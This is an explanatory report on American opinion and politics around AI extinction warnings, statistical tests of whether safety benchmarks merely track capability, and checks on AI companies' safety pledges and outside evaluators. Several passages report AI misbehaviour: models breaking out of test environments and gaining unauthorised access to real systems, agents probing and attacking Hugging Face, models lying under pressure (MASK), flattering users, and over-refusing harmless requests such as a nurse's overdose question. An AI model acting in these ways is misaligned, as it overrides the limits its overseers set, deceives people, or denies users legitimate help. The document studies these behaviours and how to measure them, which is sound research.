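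Democrats and Republicans still agreed on much of what the government should do. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and Labow reports that the share was similar in both parties. The parties disagreed more about competition with other countries and environmental damage. Campaigners may therefore win more Republican support by asking for human control than by asking for a slowdown, even if both requests would lead to the same law.

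Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on 15 September that Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll. In the AP-NORC poll two weeks later, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Voters had not yet divided by party over AI as they have over abortion or guns, which left politicians some freedom to choose a position.

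### The backlash and who promoted it

Opponents of AI regulation responded to the warnings almost immediately. President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Around the same time, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Donors from the effective altruism movement fund much of the research on AI risk.

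Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was behind the backlash. He heads The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, so he is on one side of the dispute he studied. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often each appeared per day. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, the testing group mentioned in Amodei's essay, or argued that existing liability laws made new regulation unnecessary.

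All nine lines of attack had appeared before September, and each spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with links to the White House, the AI industry and its political organisations. They included the advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI and helps fund some of the advocacy. But he also found heavy posting from people with no known ties to the industry and from a few on the left who dismissed the fears as hype.

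Johnston's data are good evidence that people with money at stake helped spread the attacks, but weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Even without coordination, hundreds of people who disliked Coxon's message would have posted about it in the same week, just as hundreds of Coxon's supporters did. To show coordination, Johnston would need more direct evidence, such as shared instructions, payments or near-identical posts. He also chose accounts because they promoted the attacks, so his counts don't measure how much of the whole debate on X the attacks made up.

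Some of the nine lines are also ordinary arguments. A person can argue on X that lawsuits would discipline AI companies better than regulators would without taking part in a campaign. Counting such posts together with insults may make the backlash look larger and less reasonable than it was. Johnston grants that well-funded groups also spread warnings about AI. His main complaint is that the people who accuse those groups of running an influence campaign seem to be running one themselves.

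He thinks the effort is working "in many ways" and points to the White House's part in it. The effort does not seem to have won over the general public. AP-NORC interviewed adults on 24–28 September, after more than two weeks of attacks, and only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI. Most Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast.

But a backlash can block a law without the public's support, because Trump can veto bills and direct federal agencies whatever most people think of his views on AI. If the warnings made his administration more hostile to regulation, they backfired with their most powerful audience, even while other Americans stayed worried. Even before September, however, the administration wanted to beat China in AI, so it might have opposed a slowdown anyway.

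### What governments and companies did next

The warnings prompted much talk of regulation, and Johnston reports that many lawmakers called for it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes a photograph of a small group of people who wanted restrictions on AI, standing with signs outside City Hall on 5 October, when the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety. Trump continued to oppose a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

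On 15 September, a week after the resignation, news broke that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create a standards body for AI. Three rivals are unlikely to have organised such a project within a week, so the plan probably began earlier. Public alarm may still have prompted them to announce it or speed it up.

None of these steps changed what an AI company may legally build, although 86% support independent safety standards. AI's low salience makes this gap less surprising. A senator who votes against a policy that almost everyone likes will lose few votes if almost nobody chooses a candidate because of it. For people who want regulation, the rise in salience that Blue Rose measured may matter more than any further rise in the share of people who are worried.

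Present harms can also lead to official action, as when eight states sued OpenAI in October. The extinction warnings may have made it easier to sue an AI company that month, but the complaint does not depend on them.

### Other explanations for the public's concern

Americans were already becoming more worried about AI before Coxon resigned. The Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey conducted on 22–28 June, found that concern had grown over several years. Gallup (2026) found before the resignation that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure had risen from 62% to 75%. In trend tables from March, Quinnipiac University (2026) reported that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier.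 The share who thought the people developing AI did not represent their interests had risen from 37% to 47%.

If opinion was rising steadily, a September poll would have found more concern than a March poll even if Coxon had kept his job. In a hypothetical case where concern starts at 50% in March and grows by one point a month, it would reach 56% in September without any warnings. If the September poll then found 60%, only four points of the rise could be attributed to the warnings and everything else that happened that month.

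That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both paused some of their testing while they added safeguards, according to MPR News. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed pacing AI development. On 16 September, the day Politico published its poll, the press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before their main attack on it. Data centres had also become an issue in major midterm races.

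The incidents are especially hard to separate from the warnings. They probably made Coxon's claims more believable, as the account of the Hugging Face attack did for focus groups in August. If so, there is no single way to divide the concern between the warnings and the incidents, because each made the other more effective. The posts might have attracted little notice if there had been no rogue agents that summer, and many people might never have connected the attack with human extinction without Coxon and Hubinger.

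A poll that was already under way when Coxon resigned could answer part of the question. For example, a firm might have interviewed 500 people on 5–7 September and another 500 on 9–11 September, using the same questions and sampling method. Since nobody planned the interviews around the resignation, the two groups should differ only by chance and by what happened in between. The second group would have heard about Coxon and Hubinger, but most would not yet have heard about Amodei's essay, so the comparison would come close to isolating the effect of the blunt warning. With groups this size, it could detect only a shift of about six points or more. Firms that run daily polls may already have the data.

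## Testing whether a safety benchmark measures safety

Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, which require a way to measure safety. Researchers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Bigger models often score higher on safety benchmarks as well as on tests of maths and general knowledge. A company can therefore advertise a higher safety score without having done anything new to make its model safer.

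Richard Ren, Steven Basart and ten colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, proposed a statistical test for this problem in 2024. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, has the same title as the post in which Adam Scholl proposed the word. They checked whether the models that do best on a safety benchmark are also the most capable ones.

### How twelve tests become one score

Ren's team first needed a single number for each model's general ability. They made a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as school maths, medical exams and common sense. They made one table for 26 chat models and another for 27 base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but haven't had the extra training that makes a chatbot.

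A five-point lead may be large on one benchmark and trivial on another, so the team standardised each column:

z = (model's score − average score of all the models) ÷ standard deviation

They then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the standardised scores that differs most from model to model. A model's capabilities score is its value on that combination:

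capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights. Benchmarks that separate the models better get more weight, as adamk explained in a discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Richard Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the paper. A plain average would probably have given similar results.

Among the chat models, the scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the average for the models in the table, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with those models.

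One number can summarise 12 tests only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The models' scores followed this pattern, with the first component capturing 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) later supported this part of the method, reporting that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

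### Comparing two rankings

The last step is to rank the models by capabilities score, rank them again by safety score, and measure how well the rankings agree. Ren's team reversed some safety scores first so that a higher number always meant a safer model. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the formula is

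ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose five models take two safety benchmarks:

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark X | d² | Rank on benchmark Y | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
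| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 22 |

For X, ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9. The most capable models are also the "safest", so a company could probably raise its score on X just by building a bigger model. For Y, ρ = 1 − (6 × 22) ÷ 120 = −0.1. Greater capability does not help on Y, so a company has to improve its score some other way. But Y might be measuring nothing, since random scores would also give a correlation near zero.

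Five models are far too few for a real test. If the safety ranks were random, 5 of the 120 possible orders, or about 4%, would still give a rank correlation of 0.9 or more.

### What the test found in 2024

Ren's team counted correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. These are the main results for chat models:

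| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with the capabilities score |
| --- | --- |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench 0.79, Chatbot Arena 0.62 |
| Recognising right and wrong | ETHICS 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA 0.81 |
| Answering hard questions used in research on supervising AI | GPQA 0.78, QuALITY 0.89 |
| Coping with tricky or altered text | ANLI 0.82, AdvGLUE 0.66, AdvGLUE++ 0.46 |
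| Avoiding social bias | Discrim-Eval 0.33, CrowS-Pairs 0.29, BBQ (ambiguous questions) −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training | −0.28 to −0.43 for three kinds of attack |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI −0.46 to −0.53 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP −0.81 to −0.88 |

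About half of the benchmarks examined correlated highly with capability. A benchmark's subject was a poor predictor of whether it did. ETHICS and the sycophancy test both concern good conduct, but more capable models did better on ETHICS and also flattered users more. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, while the sycophancy test measures how it tends to behave.

WMDP is a multiple-choice exam on dangerous subjects, and a model that answers correctly gets a lower safety score. It is therefore largely a capability test with the scoring reversed, so its strong negative correlation with capability is less surprising than it looks. A company can't improve its WMDP score by building a bigger model, but the correlation does show that bigger models know more that could help an attacker.

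Bias benchmarks mostly had low correlations, but the part of BBQ with questions whose answers are stated in the text reached 0.77. BBQ's designers included that part only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. Ren's team found that Google DeepMind had nevertheless reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is lower for better predictions and adds together two things:

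Brier score = average of (accuracy − stated confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Accuracy here means how often the model is right when it states a given confidence. Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second about 0.05. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Brier results had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first part had a correlation of 0.20. But the second correlation depends on the questions. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it was 0.48, above the team's own threshold for a low correlation.

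### What later studies confirmed and revised

The models in the 2024 study are now far behind the best ones, so its exact figures are mainly of historical interest. One correlation had already changed direction by 2024. In early tests with TruthfulQA, larger models did worse because they had picked up more popular misconceptions, but even larger models later did better. In the forum post, adamk and colleagues thought the same reversal might happen with sycophancy.

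The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), broadly supports the main finding. It covered 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which were dropped because they ranked models unreliably. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with rankings on other tests of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the more capable models did worse. The overall findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

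These results make bias benchmarks look less trustworthy than they did in 2024. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and both mistakes lower the score by the same amount.

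Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks that use an AI model to grade free-form answers tended to agree with one another, and that this shared method predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Jailbreak tests often use such a grader, while most capability benchmarks don't. This difference in grading may therefore explain some of the low correlations between the two.

Other research casts doubt on whether safety is a single property that can be measured. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three factors, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The correlations between two of the benchmarks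 and a test of unnecessary refusals ranged from −0.67 to −0.77.

This gives a company a way to safety-wash that the capability test would not detect. It could train a model to refuse anything that sounds suspicious, including a nurse's question about overdoses, and then report an excellent refusal score. Publishing the rate of unnecessary refusals alongside that score would show that the model was refusing harmless requests too.

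It is less clear whether more capable agents are more dangerous. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several benchmark developers have reported this pattern, but it does not verify their reports. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues compared models' general knowledge with how well they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 for 21 models and shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40, though the difference could be due to chance.

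### When safety really does improve with capability

An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even when scores on that benchmark correlate highly with general capability. Suppose one medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 10% of its answers, and a bigger model from the same company does so in 2%. Patients who use the bigger model are safer, even if the company did nothing but train it on more data. In that case, the company could fairly say that the bigger model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but it would be misleading to credit its safety team.

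Ren's team accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents of some kinds. They mainly argue that companies will solve much of any problem that shrinks as models get bigger, for commercial reasons, so safety researchers should work on problems that remain or get worse. This is good advice if the benchmark captures the danger. But people may prefer a model's answers in ordinary conversation while it still behaves badly in rare, high-stakes situations. A researcher who stopped working on those situations because MT-Bench scores were rising would be making a mistake. As adamk and colleagues acknowledge, a highly correlated benchmark may fail to capture the property it is meant to measure.

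The correlation also can't show what caused a score to rise. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. If every company adopted a technique that made models honest, and improved it with each release, honesty would correlate with capability. The test would then flag the honesty benchmark because safety research had succeeded. adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish causes and thought the method makes most sense when researchers compare models built with similar techniques.

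In the 2024 data, resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.79 with capability among base models, but only −0.31 among chat models. Chat training probably taught many of the stronger models to refuse requests they could otherwise have handled well.

One remedy is to remove the effect of time. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks, estimated how much each score rises with a model's release date and analysed what was left. Doing the same for safety benchmarks would show whether more capable models are safer than less capable ones from the same period. Another remedy is to test a single model before and after applying a safety technique. Even TruthfulQA can be informative in such a test, provided the technique doesn't also make the model more knowledgeable.

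GPQA's designers wanted it for experiments on how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. The result that matters in these experiments is whether supervision helps people reach the right answer. A model's raw GPQA score measures its knowledge of science, so the correlation of 0.78 is a good reason not to advertise that score as a measure of safety, but it has little bearing on the experiments.

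A correlation also leaves out the size of an improvement. If the least capable model scores 90.1% on a safety benchmark, the most capable scores 90.5%, and the rest fall between them in proportion to their capability, the correlation between capability and safety score is 1. No company could present a 0.4-point gain as major safety progress, and a useful safety technique might easily add five points. Another commenter raised this point, and adamk agreed that such a benchmark would be less open to safety-washing.

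### What a low correlation can hide

Noise pulls correlations towards zero. Roughly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in safety scores that reflects real differences between models. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliability is only 0.25, the observed correlation will be about 0.4. A bad enough benchmark can therefore pass the test simply by being bad. Ren's team warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

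Small samples add more uncertainty. Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 is based on 26 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so the true correlation could be well above the threshold of 0.40. Even this interval assumes that the models are independent, but eight of the 26 are Qwen-1.5 models of different sizes.

Wang and colleagues found that correlations from a small sample of models can be very misleading. One measure from R-Judge, a benchmark on which models judge whether an agent's past actions were unsafe, had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge in their first nine models, but only 0.16 with 20 models. Two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the trade-off disappeared with 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of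 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. A company could exploit this by choosing which models to include.

A useless model could do well on one measure in the same study, R-Judge's headline F1 score. F1 rises when a model catches more unsafe cases and falls when it raises more false alarms, but it doesn't directly count the safe cases a model recognises. Since 52.7% of the cases are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe cases from unsafe ones to some extent.

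Incompetence can also look like safety. AgentHarm gives AI agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets credit for safety, just like one that refuses. If weak agents often fail this way, safety will appear to decline as capability rises, even when strong and weak agents are equally willing to do harm.

Some benchmarks also lack a clear definition of what they measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Only 38% of them base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In addition, 68% test single exchanges, although agents now work through long series of steps.

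A correlation can't show why a company chose a benchmark. Ren's team suggest that companies want to look responsible, that researchers describe ordinary work as safety work to win grants, and that people assume anything from a well-known safety team must be about safety. These explanations are plausible, but the team's statistics don't test them. Google DeepMind may have reported the wrong half of BBQ to impress the public or because somebody misunderstood it. An investigator would need other evidence to tell which, such as internal messages or a record of what the company did after someone pointed out the problem.

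### Who has taken up the recommendations

Ren's team recommended that people who create a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and try to design benchmarks that bigger models do not automatically do better on. The team also recommended that companies not claim to have made a model safer unless its safety has improved by more than its general progress would explain, and that they recheck the correlations as training methods change.

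Some of the same researchers followed their own advice in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which separates honesty from accuracy. They put a model in a situation that rewarded saying something false, then asked it neutral questions to find out what it treated as true. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the model's answers to the neutral questions, whether or not those answers were correct. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

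The negative figure may partly reflect how MASK scores models. A model with no consistent belief about a question cannot lie about it, so ignorance may make small models look honest. MASK is still a clear improvement on using TruthfulQA to measure honesty, because a model can't get a better honesty score just by knowing more facts.

Researchers who study benchmarks have taken the criticism seriously. The work appeared at NeurIPS 2024, and *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of safety benchmark developers, cites it among the known criticisms of such tests. Wang and colleagues adjusted some of their safety results for general knowledge. But such checks are still unusual. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026) described benchmark scores as "rarely audited for what they measure", even though they influence decisions about which models to release and buy.

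The companies' own reports have changed less. Two years after Ren's team criticised Google DeepMind for using part of the BBQ benchmark, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for recent commercial releases.

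## Checking companies' safety promises against their conduct

Many safety claims are about how a company behaves, which benchmarks of its models don't measure. A company may promise to test a model before releasing it, protect it from theft, or stop training it if it becomes too dangerous. Outsiders can grade the company's published policies, compare its old promises with what it did later, work inside it as evaluators, or take it to court. Anyone can see that a promise has disappeared from a website, but finding out whether staff ran a test properly usually takes access to the company or a court order.

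### Report cards for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each domain. They graded against an absolute standard, chose how much weight to give each indicator, and explained their grades in writing. The panel included Stuart Russell, coauthor of the standard textbook on AI, Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who founded an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

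| Company | Overall grade and score | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | C− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | C− | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | D− |
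| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D− |

Small differences between these grades mean little. Anthropic just missed a B−, which starts at 2.7. If one of the seven experts had graded it one notch (0.3 points) higher in every domain, its score would have risen by about 0.04, and it would probably have got the B−. Z.ai leads Alibaba by only 0.01 points. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is more than two points, which is much harder to explain by one expert's grading.

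The overall grade also combines dangers that readers may want to judge separately. Meta ranks above Alibaba overall but below it on current harms. Anthropic earned a B− on current harms and a D+ on existential safety, where six of the nine companies failed. The panel doubted two popular methods in existential safety research, studying a model's internal workings and reading its written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". The grades for current harms rely partly on safety benchmarks, whose scores may reflect general capability.

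The index depends heavily on what companies publish. The institute also sent them a survey, and the five that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions. But answering also gives the graders more evidence to credit, and one of the 37 indicators is whether the company engaged with the survey. A low grade can therefore mean bad conduct or missing evidence. For example, the index reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which doesn't establish that xAI has no such team.

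A high grade can be undeserved, because a company can publish an excellent policy and ignore it. A grader who reads only the policy will not find out. The institute tries to catch this by examining incidents, lobbying and how companies treat whistleblowers, as well as documents. It found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

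The institute also campaigns for AI safety rules in the United States. Its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* lists a multimillion-dollar campaign for them, launched in early 2026. Another of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the statement, promoted by the institute, that calls for a ban on superintelligence. A company can therefore lose marks for thinking a ban would be a mistake. Some of the graders are campaigners too. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

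The grades still have some value. One indicator in 37 probably has little effect on the total, and the institute publishes the evidence it gave the experts, so sceptical readers can check it. But the experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are secret, so outsiders can't calculate how much a company's politics affected its score.

The index's finding about broken promises depends less on the graders' judgment, because anyone can check it by comparing the companies' old and new policies. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels.

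### Comparing old promises with later conduct

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Other companies joined later, bringing the total to 16.

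Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and looked for public evidence that each company had met it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies got zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54% (17 × 16 ÷ 5).

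A company that scored zero for security may still protect its models well but prefer not to describe how, because the details could help thieves. The study shows that the public could not tell whether most companies had kept their security promise. Companies could fix that by letting an independent inspector examine their security and publish only a verdict.

Sometimes a company changes the promise itself. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which became a model for other companies' safety frameworks and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches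 its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic fell behind on safety.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a system of Risk Reports with outside reviews, and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In Krishan (2026), *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the safety index, says Anthropic will consider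 a pause only if its competitors pause too.

Anthropic openly explained its reasons, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the world could become less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risk that the company had hoped for. In a statement included in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

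The argument about rivals is reasonable. If three companies are about equally advanced and one stops, the other two can still build what it feared, and it may have less influence over how they do it. But people could have made the same argument in 2023. Competition was the obvious reason to want an unconditional promise then, since a company doesn't need a promise to make it stop when stopping is easy. Anthropic's better defence is that it expected other companies and governments to follow its example, and they didn't.

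In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He says many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business plans.

Whether Anthropic broke the promise or legitimately revised it depends partly on what people understood it to have promised. The policy had always been a voluntary document that Anthropic updated from time to time. Someone who read it as a description of current plans was not misled, because Anthropic announced the change on the day it took effect. An employee who joined because Anthropic had bound itself to stop has a stronger complaint. Anthropic benefited from looking unusually careful for more than two years, then dropped the promise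 before the public had seen it make a major sacrifice to keep it. The original promise may have been sincere, but readers should give little credit for a promise that its maker can cancel when keeping it becomes difficult.

The new policy dropped Anthropic's promise to stop, but its Risk Reports and their outside reviews give the public more evidence than a pledge does, which makes it easier for others to argue that the company should stop. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support what Anthropic said about the danger of AI automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

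Anthropic also lists every version of the policy with its dates, and publishes marked-up copies that show what changed. It issued version 3.1 on 2 April, 3.2 on 29 April and 3.3 on 26 May. Anyone checking whether the company followed its policy has to find out which version was in force at the time.

The change at Anthropic was part of a wider retreat. Nong told Krishan that OpenAI had attached similar conditions to its pledge, while Google DeepMind and Meta "voided those commitments entirely". Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, says in the same article that people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race" and that only binding standards for everyone can work. Nong and Tegmark have an interest in this conclusion because their institute campaigns for such standards. But Anthropic also blames competition and a lack of regulation, which supports their conclusion.

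A company can also keep a promise and still alarm people who relied on it. In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. It objected to fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but its limits did not rule out AI that helps people choose targets. Press reports later linked its model to an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Iran. Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. Nong objects that the limits prohibit certain uses instead of certain outcomes. If the reports are right, someone checking Anthropic's conduct against its limits would find no breach but might still conclude that the limits were badly drawn.

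### Letting outsiders in

A researcher inside a company can examine unreleased models and internal test results, and talk to the people who ran the tests. Amodei offered this access in September 2026. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun by giving this access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed its Risk Reports. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would show the evidence to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions.

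Six METR employees got Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can make them remove information in categories the two sides agreed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic decides what falls into these categories.

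METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a useful protection because if Anthropic removed an embarrassing test result by labelling it a design secret, METR could tell readers that it disagreed with the removal, though not what was missing.

Two METR publications of 5 November show what such access can achieve and how much it can leave hidden. Both concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. With faster research, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them, and Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

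Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed in tone. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence may well have been true, but it left out most of the doubt. No scorecard based on public documents could have detected this omission, and 1.97 is close enough to 2 that a reader would want to know about it.

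METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had a larger problem, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. That right was much broader than the categories Anthropic described in October. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

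That may be a good reason. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing it could make the race more dangerous. But the public then has to trust METR's reading of the evidence, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. METR did at least disclose the removals and describe which kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Removals were a much smaller problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text said so.

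In October 2026 METR reported that a review of OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents had found several previously unknown weaknesses. A scorecard might have given OpenAI credit for having the system.

Whether the findings can be trusted depends on who produces them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

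METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026, so it doesn't rely on fees from the companies it evaluates. But it acknowledges that it depends on them for access to their models and for free use of those models in its research. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR may meet the financial part of that test more easily than the operational part, since it could do little research on the most advanced models if the companies denied it access.

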